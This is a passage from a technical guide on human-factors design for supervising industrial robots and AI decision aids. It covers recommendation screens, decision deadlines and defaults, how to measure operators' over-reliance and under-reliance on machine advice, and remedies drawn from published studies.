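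Offering several options gives operators little protection if all the options rest on the same mistaken assumption. In the targeting experiment, people with a choice of three pairings were still vulnerable to wrong advice. If a sorting robot's software misdiagnoses a failed lamp as a batch of dark parts, it may offer three ways to handle dark parts and none that addresses the lamp. At least one option should therefore still make sense if the diagnosis is wrong, such as stopping the line until a technician has looked.

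Comparing options also takes time, which an operator with many robots may not have. *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* (Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues, 2017) describes software that recommends the operator's next action by estimating which one would help the team most in the near future. In search-and-rescue trials with ten robots and 44 inexperienced operators, in simulation and with real machines, the advice improved both the team's performance and the operators' satisfaction. The trials show that a single recommendation can help when the operator's main difficulty is deciding which robot needs attention. They do not show that one recommendation is better than two, because they compared advice only with no advice.

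### Before or after the person has formed a view

The pilots who sketched their own routes planned one leg at a time. They had to zoom in on the edge of the storm to choose where to turn, which led many to consider what would happen if the storm moved. In the first case, six of these ten pilots chose a route that stayed farther from the storm than the computer's. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes took the computer's route, often after checking it only on a map of the whole country.

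In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) extended the experiment to 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes from the ground. They concluded that an early suggestion can change how people assess the situation as well as which solution they choose. Operators may therefore be unable to give an independent opinion once they have seen the recommendation.

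Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some designs made people give their own answer before they saw the software's, wait for the advice, or request it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others.

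Later research weakens the case for the answer-first design as a general rule. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI support. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer first may therefore reduce over-reliance but make people more stubborn. The extra step did not make the radiologists slower overall, so the concern is more about the quality of decisions than the time they take.

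The choice also depends on how much time the operator has. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from those who did not. A design that works for a manager with ten minutes may therefore be wrong for an operator with 20 seconds.

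A reasonable compromise for the operator is to show the evidence slightly before the recommendation, or above it on the screen, without requiring a separate answer. A manager has time to record a preferred option before seeing the recommendation. To make managers less likely to cling to that option, the screen can include a field for their main reason and then show what evidence would favour a different choice.

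### Confidence, reasons and predicted consequences

A confidence figure is useful only if it describes the decision the person has to make. The sorting arm's confidence of 0.42 in the red box, for example, is not the probability that a lamp has failed or that calling the worker will help. The screen could instead show how often the same recommendation was correct in similar cases, if somebody has checked the outcomes.

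The confidence figure should also change with the situation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, tested this on aircraft icing with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change during the flight. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, which would help on a factory floor too.

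Showing operators a model's confidence does not always improve their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that it helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make the decisions they made with its help more accurate. They suggest that people also need knowledge the model lacks. A low confidence score may correctly warn a remote operator that the software's output about a part is uncertain, but it cannot help much if the operator has only the same dark image the software used.

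Explanations have a similar weakness. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. In some conditions, people and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations helped no more than just showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

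Some explanations can still help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people, in which an AI helped them find the way out of mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and notes that harder tasks and more elaborate explanations have both been associated with more over-reliance.

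A good reason for a recommendation is one the operator can check quickly. "The model is uncertain" gives the operator nothing to check. A live picture beside one from an hour earlier lets the operator see whether the scene has gone dark. An operator has no quick way to tell whether a coloured map of the pixels that influenced the classifier is right, though it may look more scientific.

Predicted consequences help people compare actions. Alaska Airlines tested software called Flyways that alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they plan a route, such as a small change that would save seven minutes. During a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, according to Aerospace America. They may have had good reasons to refuse the rest, so this figure is not evidence that they relied on the software too little.

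However, a precise forecast can hide the assumption it rests on. The pilots on the flight to San Antonio could compare the fuel and arrival time of each route, but neither figure included the risk that the storms would move. A recommendation should therefore state what happens if its diagnosis is wrong as well as if it is right. For example, sending parts to a worker wastes some labour if the lamp is fine, but letting the arm continue fills the boxes with wrong parts if the lamp has failed.

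### Chat, dashboards and touchscreens

Managers can also ask a chatbot for the relevant data instead of finding it on a dashboard. Figliè and colleagues compared the two interfaces in a study of 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used one interface to complete three increasingly difficult tasks with the same simulated factory data. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and retrieved machine signals, alarms and maintenance records.

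| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.3% | 85.7% |
| Medium | 86.6% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 47.0% | 50.2% |

The chatbot reduced mental workload in all three tasks, but its advantage in the hardest task was less than half as large as in the easiest. It saved time mainly in the less demanding tasks. Its lead in accuracy was clear only in the easy task, and the small difference in the hard task could be due to chance. Participants were no more willing to base a decision solely on the chatbot than solely on the dashboard.

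Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so fatigue or practice may explain part of the change. A current model might also do better on the hard task. But the difficulty that Figliè and colleagues identify also comes from the chat format, because a person comparing several figures must remember earlier messages or scroll back to them, while a dashboard keeps the figures in view. They recommend combining chat with a dashboard. On a sorting line, a manager could ask when the errors began and get an answer that highlights the relevant hours on the chart.

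If an operator rejects a recommendation and takes over the arm, the controls also matter. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators*, García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Bristol to guide a robot arm in Genoa as it wiped a surface. They used a joystick, a touchscreen that showed the view from the robot's camera, and a mode in which one click started a recorded movement. On the touchscreen, the arm followed the person's finger while software controlled how hard it pressed.

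The median time was 2.5 minutes with the touchscreen and 5.4 minutes with the joystick. On a wavy path, people covered 90.7% of the target area with the touchscreen and 84.1% with the joystick. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, the joystick scored 52, the touchscreen 43 and the one-click mode 31. The one-click mode is not a realistic alternative because it works only when the task is fully known and nothing moves.

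Estimated trust followed a different pattern and was slightly higher with the joystick than with the touchscreen. Most participants already knew how to use game controllers, which might explain the difference. García Cárdenas and colleagues estimated trust indirectly, from performance and bodily signals such as skin conductance, and their participants were not professional operators.

The experiment tested ways to control an arm, not ways to present recommendations, but it has an implication for recommendation screens. If accepting takes one tap and refusing takes several minutes with a joystick, a busy operator has a strong reason to accept. The screen should offer at least one other safe action that is just as easy to choose.

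### If nobody answers

A countdown should show the time left to decide, not the time left before the harm. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. The paper describes this for power grids, where operators must relieve an overloaded line before it disconnects automatically.

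Suppose the sorting arm has stopped and parts will begin to fall off the belt in 24 seconds. Stopping the belt's feeder takes four seconds, so the operator has 20 seconds to decide. The screen should count down from 20, because with a countdown from 24, some operators would answer too late. Actions that take different times need separate deadlines, and the screen should remove an option once it can no longer work.

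The screen also has to show what will happen when the countdown reaches zero. For the sorting line, stopping the feeder is a good default because the machine can do it alone, it works whether or not the lamp has failed, and someone can easily reverse it. The recommended action may be a poor default. For example, sending parts to hand sorting is useless if the worker has left the belt.

Choosing "can't tell" should immediately trigger the default and bring in someone who can find out more. Without this option, an operator who is unsure has to guess or let the time run out. In Austin, an agent who could not see the stop arms would have needed a way to keep the car where it was. Waiting can also cause problems, as the blocked streets in San Francisco showed, so the request should go quickly to a second person with a better view.

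An answer that would remove a protection already in place also deserves an extra check. The Austin car had stopped correctly, and a single "No" was enough to release it. In such cases, the machine can ask for a second confirmation or compare the answer with its own sensor readings. One tap is enough for an answer that only keeps the machine stopped.

### A screen for an operator with 20 seconds

At 10:42, the pictures from Arm 3 suddenly go dark. The software stops the arm before it picks up another part, and an operator who supervises several arms has 20 seconds to respond. The values in this example are invented.

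| Field | What the operator gets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A sound and a vibration on the wrist | The operator may be looking at another arm |
| Machine and state | "Arm 3 holding still, gripper empty" | The operator knows where the problem is and that nothing is about to fall |
| Two pictures | "Live" and "One hour ago" | The operator can check the diagnosis at a glance |
| Observation and likely cause | "Dark since 10:42. Probably a failed lamp." | This separates what the camera measured from what the software inferred |
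| Recommended action | A button: "Sort by hand (suggested)". Beside it: "Worker at belt" | With so little time, the operator should not have to invent a response or look for a worker |
| Other answers | Two buttons of the same size: "Keep arm sorting" and "Can't tell" | The operator can refuse the recommendation or admit uncertainty |
| Consequences | "Half speed until repair. If wrong: lost output only." | The operator can see that following the recommendation by mistake would do little harm |
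| Track record | "17 of 20 correct" | This describes recommendations in similar cases, not the classifier's confidence in a colour |
| Countdown and default | "20 seconds. No answer: feeder stops." | The operator knows how long remains and what silence will do |

The vibration is worth testing because operators already have a lot to look at. Bragg and colleagues describe a simulator study with 24 pilots in which vibration was a promising way to convey information about icing. The labels on the pictures have to be large because, in the flight-planning experiment, some pilots studied the forecast when they should have looked at the current weather, apparently without noticing which map was on the screen.

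"Keep arm sorting" needs a second tap, with the question "Does the live picture look normal?" It is the only button that lets the arm act again without a person sorting the parts, so a mistake here could put the wrong parts in the boxes. "Can't tell" stops the feeder at once and calls a technician.

Reading the screen's 48 words at four words per second takes 12 seconds, which leaves eight to look at the pictures and decide. That is little time for someone who has just been dealing with another arm. A fixed layout helps because trained operators will know where to look and won't need to read every label. If tests show that slower operators still need 30 seconds, the manager should give the arm more room to wait or let the feeder stop automatically before the alert.

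The display has no autonomy-ratio chart, chat window or list of past alarms. These could help explain the fault, but not within 20 seconds. A separate button could open them after the line is safe.

### A screen for a manager choosing a recovery policy

The operator has sent the parts to hand sorting, and a technician expects to replace the lamp in one to three hours. The manager now has to choose how the line will run until then. To decide, the manager needs a comparison of policies as well as the chart and settings on the *CAIS-DMA* display.

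Suppose the line handles 300 parts an hour. If the arm does not learn from the dark pictures, it needs help with 60% of the parts. If it does learn, it needs help with 60% for the first half hour and 30% after that, but the worker has to sort another 120 parts when the arm relapses in normal light. The table shows how many parts the worker would sort because of the fault.

| Policy | Repair after 1 hour | Repair after 3 hours |
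|---|---|---|
| Stop learning, and let the worker sort doubtful parts | 180 | 540 |
| Keep learning from the worker | 255 | 435 |
| Sort everything by hand | 300 | 900 |

Learning saves work only if the repair takes longer than 1 hour and 50 minutes. Since the technician's estimate includes both shorter and longer times, the screen should not present one policy as clearly best. If engineers can restore a copy of the controller from before the fault, there is no relapse, and learning never makes more work for the worker in this example. Sorting everything by hand takes the most work but avoids errors that the arm might make with high confidence.

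The manager's screen would contain these fields:

- **The fault and the expected repair time.** The range of one to three hours is more useful than an average of two, because the best policy changes within it.
- **The manager's first choice and reason.** The manager enters these before the software shows its ranking. There is enough time, and an early recommendation could discourage the manager from considering what the software has missed, such as a worker who has to leave at noon.
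- **Charts of the autonomy ratio and sorting errors.** They share a time axis and mark when the lamp failed. The errors come from a sample that someone has checked.
- **The three policies side by side.** For each one, the manager sees the worker's load, the output, the expected sorting errors and the effect of the relapse. The policies differ in kind, so the choice is a real one.
- **Evidence for and against each policy.** The case against learning, for example, would include the relapse after the last lamp failure. This makes it harder to reject a policy for one defect without looking for defects in the others.
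- **The recommendation and what would change it.** "Stop learning if the repair takes less than 1 hour 50 minutes" gives the manager something to check with the technician. A score of 0.71 for the same policy would not.
- **The source of each forecast.** The screen distinguishes simulations from real faults and gives the number of similar cases. Three earlier lamp failures are useful evidence, but not enough for a precise prediction.
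- **A question box.** The manager can ask for details in ordinary language, and each answer highlights the data behind it on the charts.
- **An end time and a default.** The policy expires when the light returns or the shift ends, so that a temporary setting does not become permanent. Until the manager chooses, learning stays off and the worker sorts all the parts.

The manager can accept a policy, change its settings or write a different one. The screen then sends the operator and the worker a short description of the choice. The worker needs to know whether the arm is learning, because a careless demonstration affects only one part if learning is off but may affect many if it is on.

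## Measuring and correcting over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is following a machine's recommendation when it is wrong, and under-reliance is refusing or ignoring one when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, called these errors misuse and disuse. An operator who accepts 90% of a machine's recommendations may be relying on it well or badly, depending on which ones they refuse. A manager has to measure both errors, because a change that reduces one often increases the other.

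### Counting both errors in the log

Suppose an operator on a sorting line responds to 200 recommendations, and an inspector later finds that 160 of the recommendations were right and 40 were wrong.

| Recommendation | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Wrong | 28 | 12 | 40 |

The operator accepted 28 of the 40 wrong recommendations, so over-reliance is 70%. They refused 8 of the 160 right ones, so under-reliance is 5%. Neither rate can be calculated from the overall acceptance rate of 90%.

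The pair's success also depends on what the operator did after each refusal. If the operator chose correctly after refusing each of the 12 wrong recommendations and incorrectly after refusing each of the eight right ones, the pair was right 152 + 12 = 164 times, or 82%. That is only four more than the software alone, which would have been right 80% of the time. If the operator had found the right action after only seven of the 12 wrong recommendations they refused, the pair would have done worse than the software.

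With only 40 wrong recommendations, the true rate of over-reliance could plausibly be between 55% and 82%, and the pair's small lead over the software could be due to chance. Over-reliance is harder to measure with better software because errors are rarer. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, it takes about 2,000 recommendations to collect 40 errors.

The inspector should grade each recommendation without knowing how the operator responded. Refused recommendations are harder to grade because nobody carried them out. An operator who refused "Sort by hand" because the worker had left the belt was right, even if the lamp had failed. The log should therefore record the reason for each refusal. Unanswered requests should be counted separately, because an operator who was busy with another arm has not judged the recommendation.

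### What the operator would have done alone

An operator who accepts a right recommendation may have been about to do the same thing anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore record each person's first answer before the advice appears. They then calculate two shares:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
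- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where their first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

Here are the same 200 recommendations with invented first answers:

| Advice | First answer | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | 130 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 22 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

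Relative AI reliance is 22/30, or 73%, and relative self-reliance is 12/24, or 50%. The eight refusals of correct advice are 27% of the cases in which the operator needed help, though they looked negligible as 5% of all 160 cases. Over-reliance looks milder than before because in 16 of the 28 cases the operator would have been wrong even without the advice.

Two studies can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour. This operator's over-reliance would be 70% by the simple count and 50% by the second method. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten used the simple count, ten used the measures from Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third scheme.

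Schemmer and colleagues also give a condition for the pair to beat the software:

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

RSR is relative self-reliance, and RAIR is relative AI reliance. IA is the number of cases where the operator's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and CA is the number where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. In the example, 12 is greater than 8, so the pair does better than the software. This condition does not show that the pair also does better than the operator working alone, which requires the advice to correct more errors than it causes. Here it corrected 22 and caused 12. The operator alone would have been right 154 times, or 77%.

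First answers take time to collect, and research on answer-first displays has found that giving one can change how a person treats the advice. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating first answers from cases that people solved without advice. A manager could also ask for first answers on a random sample of requests for which the machine can wait safely. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses people's own predictions to set a higher standard, the best performance the person and the software could reach by combining their information.

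### Why a trust questionnaire cannot replace the log

A questionnaire takes less work than grading 200 recommendations, but it measures people's attitudes rather than their reliance on the advice. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice that was wrong half the time. One group also saw which words had influenced the software. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% in that group and 29.6% in the other, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Relative self-reliance barely differed. Average trust in the two groups was 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale, so a manager who had only the questionnaire would have concluded that highlighting the words made no difference.

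People who trusted the software more were still more likely to follow its advice, both when it was right and when it was wrong. A high trust score may therefore indicate that an operator is willing to follow recommendations, but not that they can tell good ones from bad ones.

The trust people report can also differ from how they act. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, let people choose whether to follow a robot through two virtual mazes. In one version, participants could lose a bonus of up to a dollar if they were slow. After the robot had guided them badly, reported trust fell by 53%, but 42 of 60 people used it again, compared with 25 of 30 whose robot had done well. Some people said they had followed the bad robot out of curiosity, or because any help seemed better than none.

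In the other version, participants imagined escaping from a building in an emergency. Trust again fell by 53% after bad guidance, but this time about half the participants stopped using the robot. The same fall in trust therefore accompanied a small change in behaviour in one version and a large change in the other.

Questionnaires about skill have a similar weakness. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) points out that these questionnaires measure what people believe about their ability, not the ability itself. Once the log shows that reliance has changed, a manager can still use a questionnaire to find out why.

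### Why people accept wrong recommendations

Checking a reliable machine is seldom worth the effort. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong and each check takes 15 seconds, an operator spends 25 minutes on checks for every error found. Skipping the checks may be sensible if an error would put one part in the wrong box, but not if it could injure someone. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes, and over-rely less when a wrong answer would have worse consequences for them.

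Rare errors are also harder to notice when people do look. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find a target object in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Divided attention makes over-reliance worse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two related problems. Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, and it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to errors of omission, such as missing a jammed arm because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, such as following a wrong recommendation to send good parts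 to hand sorting.

Parasuraman and Manzey found automation complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners. Automation bias also affected teams, so adding a second operator does not necessarily prevent it. These problems are a particular concern for remote operators, whose employers expect them to divide their attention among several machines.

Time pressure also leaves less opportunity to check, so accepting becomes the easiest response.

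Over months, operators can also lose the skill they need to recognise a wrong recommendation. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In procedures without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

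Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish long-term dependence on a tool from over-reliance in a single decision. They argue that losing a skill matters less if the tool is highly reliable and the skill is narrow, as with calculators and mental arithmetic. By that test, losing the ability to sort colours by eye may be tolerable. Losing the ability to work out why an arm has stopped is more serious, because the operator needs it when the software has failed.

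A manager can weigh the routine gains from automation that Onnasch and colleagues found against the losses when it fails. Suppose a recommendation saves an operator 10 seconds on each routine job, but a failure adds 300 seconds because the operator has lost track of the situation. The software saves time overall if it fails on fewer than one job in 31. However, average time doesn't account for injuries, so it is a poor guide if a failure could trap somebody's hand.

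### People who followed a robot against the evidence

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known robot experiment on over-reliance. A robot first guided 26 people to a meeting room, and half of them saw it perform poorly on the way. It entered the wrong room and drove in circles, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). When artificial smoke later filled the building and the smoke alarm sounded, all 26 followed the robot's directions to an exit at the back instead of leaving through the marked doorway they had used to enter.

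The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had just failed. They suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. In further trials, they told some participants the robot had broken down, and those people still followed it. Some participants obeyed when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The main result is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it first appears. Smoke filled the hallway people had entered through, and the robot pointed to another exit, so following it was not clearly a mistake. The dark-room trials are closer to real over-reliance, but they had few participants. Most of the volunteers were students, and none had worked with the robot long enough to learn its faults.

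The result also contrasts with the virtual emergency, in which about half the participants stopped using the robot after one failure. This may be because they chose whether to use it before entering the next maze, when they had time to remember the failure, whereas the people in the building had to decide with an alarm sounding and the robot in front of them.

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied a milder conflict in *Who Should I Believe?* They showed 176 people a video in which a home-care robot tells its user to take medication at 4 pm, but the user remembers 5 pm. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 people chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time, so 68.1% of those who chose one of the two times chose the robot's.

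People's explanations of the conflict mattered more than their trust scores. Of those who thought the user had made a mistake, 87.3% followed the robot. Of the 35 who blamed the robot, 16 still followed it, as did 12 of the 35 who thought someone else had changed the settings. Trust in the robot's performance averaged 4.68 among people who chose its time and 4.25 among those who chose the remembered time, but the difference was not statistically significant.

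Wang and colleagues interpret the results as overtrust but do not establish which time was correct. A stored schedule may well be more accurate than a person's memory, so choosing 4 pm was not necessarily an error. It is more worrying that nearly half of those who suspected a fault in the robot would have obeyed it anyway. In a real home, the best response would be to check the prescription, and a good recommendation screen would offer that option.

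### Why people refuse right recommendations

Operators who get frequent false alarms learn that an alarm usually means nothing and become less willing to respond, a problem known as alarm fatigue. This can happen even with a good monitor if failures are rare. In tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, about two in three of a gripper monitor's alarms were correct. If the robot failed half as often and the monitor worked equally well, fewer than half of its alarms would be correct. Improving the controller can therefore worsen alarm fatigue.

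*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined results from 20 studies of aids that detect or diagnose faults. People did worse with an aid than without one if it was right less than about 70% of the time. That figure is useful as a warning level but isn't a safe default, because an aid above it can still make people perform worse. For the pilots in the icing study, the break-even figure was about 83%.

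In a laboratory experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), false alarms hurt overall performance more than missed faults did. The false alarms made people slower to respond to alarms and less willing to rely on the system when it was silent. An alarm threshold that meets the calculated break-even false-alarm rate may therefore still be too low if operators start ignoring alarms.

One memorable error can have a similar effect. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a term from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Participants seemed to forgive their own mistakes more easily than the model's.

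Algorithm aversion is not inevitable, since most people in the maze with the bonus kept using a robot after it had failed them. Aversion probably depends on how serious the error was and whether there is a better alternative. On a sorting line, a hundred misplaced parts may reduce reliance less than one swing of the arm towards a worker.

Operators may also refuse a recommendation because they have information the software lacks. A worker may know that a batch of parts is oily, or that a colleague is about to return with a spare lamp. If an inspector later grades the refusal from the camera images alone, good judgement will look like under-reliance. Several refusals for the same reason are evidence that the software needs more information, and training operators to comply would make matters worse.

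Other refusals come from overconfidence. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people's illusion of their own competence can keep them from relying on software appropriately. Agreement can strengthen such an illusion. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in teams, with two AI agents on each team. When a team's first answer was wrong, and one agent agreed with it while the other gave the right answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Two monitors that use the same dark picture could mislead an operator in the same way if both confirm what the operator already believes.

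### Which error is more common

In the quiz experiment, teams overall missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the agents and gave up 1.7% of their right first answers for wrong ones. These figures do not establish that under-reliance is more common, because they have different denominators. The 1.7% is a share of all right first answers, including those for which the agents gave no wrong advice, so it is lower than the over-reliance rate would be under the earlier calculation.

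The same players made the opposite error, over-reliance, more often when they had to decide whether an agent could answer without their approval. Teams could mute an agent that was losing them points. They did so later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases and earlier in 18%. The early decisions were further from the ideal moment, coming almost ten questions too soon on average. People who are cautious about accepting a single suggestion may still leave a failing machine in control for too long.

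Schemmer and colleagues found more under-reliance than over-reliance. Without the highlighted words, people rejected correct advice about 70% of the time when their first answer was wrong, and followed wrong advice about 28% of the time when their first answer was right. But the task was so difficult that people were right only slightly more often than chance, and answering alone first may have made them cling to their answers. The wider literature doesn't settle which problem is more common either. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 studies measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance, and 20 of the 22 studies used beginners.

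The number of each kind of error also depends on the software's accuracy. The operator in the worked example made 28 errors of over-reliance and eight of under-reliance. Suppose the same operator receives 1,000 recommendations from better software that is wrong only 2% of the time. At the same rates, they would accept 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations and refuse 49 of the 980 right ones. Under-reliance would now be the more common error, even though the operator's behaviour had not changed.

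Knowing which error is more common is therefore of little help to a manager who doesn't also know the error rates, the software's accuracy and the harm each error does. If refusing a correct recommendation wastes a minute and accepting a wrong one wastes an hour, the 14 wrong acceptances waste far more time than the 49 wrong refusals.

### Remedies

Telling operators to be more careful is cheap, but it can make the pair perform worse. Peh and colleagues propose scoring tests of checking with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell right from wrong output from their general readiness to reject it. The ability is

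d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations refused) − z(share of right recommendations refused)

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the operator in the example, d′ is z(0.30) − z(0.05) = −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12. The table shows what happens if the operator becomes more suspicious with the same d′, and what happens if d′ rises to 2.

| Operator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Pair is right |
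|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 70% | 5% | 82% |
| More suspicious, same ability | 40% | 19% | 77% |
| Better ability | 36% | 5% | 89% |

Suspicion alone reduces over-reliance by 30 points, but the operator and software together then perform worse than the software would by itself. A manager who measured only over-reliance would see both kinds of change as a success. A remedy should therefore help operators tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

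#### Practice with failures

Operators learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing that failures are possible. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process with a fault-diagnosis program. Those who experienced wrong diagnoses in training later checked the program's advice more thoroughly. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Practice with failures therefore helps, but a dangerous machine still needs safeguards that do not depend on such practice.

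Too many dramatic failures can cause algorithm aversion. In the virtual emergency, half the participants stopped relying on the system after a single bad run. Training should therefore also have operators practise accepting recommendations that look odd but are right.

#### Feedback on outcomes

An operator who never learns what happened to the parts cannot tell which recommendations should have been accepted. The quiz teams could see how their agents performed, and their share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. When the agents disagreed, the teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that feedback caused the improvement, because the questions changed between rounds and no comparison group played without feedback.

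If a manager contacts operators only when they have accepted a wrong recommendation, refusing becomes the safer choice for them personally. Feedback should also cover correct recommendations that operators refused, and should report results in batches so that one bad afternoon does not carry too much weight. Gor and colleagues suspect that early drops in an agent's accuracy led some teams to mute it too soon.

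#### Planted faults

Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, then shows the screeners whether they spotted them. A manager could likewise insert a wrong recommendation occasionally, while blocking the machine from carrying it out. Operators would then see errors more often and get immediate feedback.

Planting errors also speeds up measurement. If one real recommendation in 100 is wrong, the manager needs about 4,000 recommendations to collect 40 errors. Adding one planted error for every 50 recommendations reduces this to about 1,300. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the manager should report results for the two separately. Operators who see three times as many errors as the software makes may also start to refuse good recommendations. They should know that some errors are planted and learn straight away which ones,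 so that they do not blame the software for them.

#### Regular manual work

Working without recommendations preserves skill, provided that operators practise the tasks they would otherwise get worse at. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand had mostly survived long use of automation. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

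For a cobot operator, an hour of guiding the arm by joystick may be less valuable than diagnosing several stopped arms with the recommendations hidden. Manual sessions reduce output and can encourage under-reliance if they contain only easy cases, because operators may start to overrate their own judgement. Recording operators' answers during these sessions solves this problem and also provides the unaided decisions needed to estimate what operators would answer before seeing a recommendation.

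#### Reliability by situation

An overall accuracy figure can hide the situations in which an operator should be suspicious. Suppose 150 of the 200 recommendations came in normal light and 142 of them were right, while 50 came in dim light and only 18 were right. The software is still right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time in normal light and 36% in dim light. If the operator accepted every recommendation in normal light and refused every one in dim light, the operator and software together would be right 87% of the time, under the same assumptions as before.

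The evidence for this remedy is mixed, partly because researchers have tested different kinds of information. Updates on an aid's confidence helped pilots deal with icing, but Raees and Papangelis list displays of AI uncertainty among the measures with no effect on appropriate reliance. In the quiz experiment, teams that chose an answer by the agents' confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time, because the scores were not comparable. Gor and colleagues also recommend showing users the software's past successes and failures in each subject, but did not test such a display.

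Operators can apply even accurate figures too broadly. An operator who refuses everything in dim light also rejects the 18 recommendations that were right. If an update fixes the fault, the old figure will encourage under-reliance until enough new cases have accumulated. The display should therefore show the number of cases and the software version behind each figure, and the manager should withdraw the figure when the controller or the lighting changes.

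## Testing the oversight and assigning responsibility

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of a robot's failures, the operator responds correctly to 95% of its alarms, and 95% of those responses work. If these steps are independent, the system handles 0.95³, or about 86%, of failures. They are rarely independent, because a dark camera image can cause errors by both the monitor and the operator. The manager therefore has to test the system as a whole, with real operators doing their usual work.

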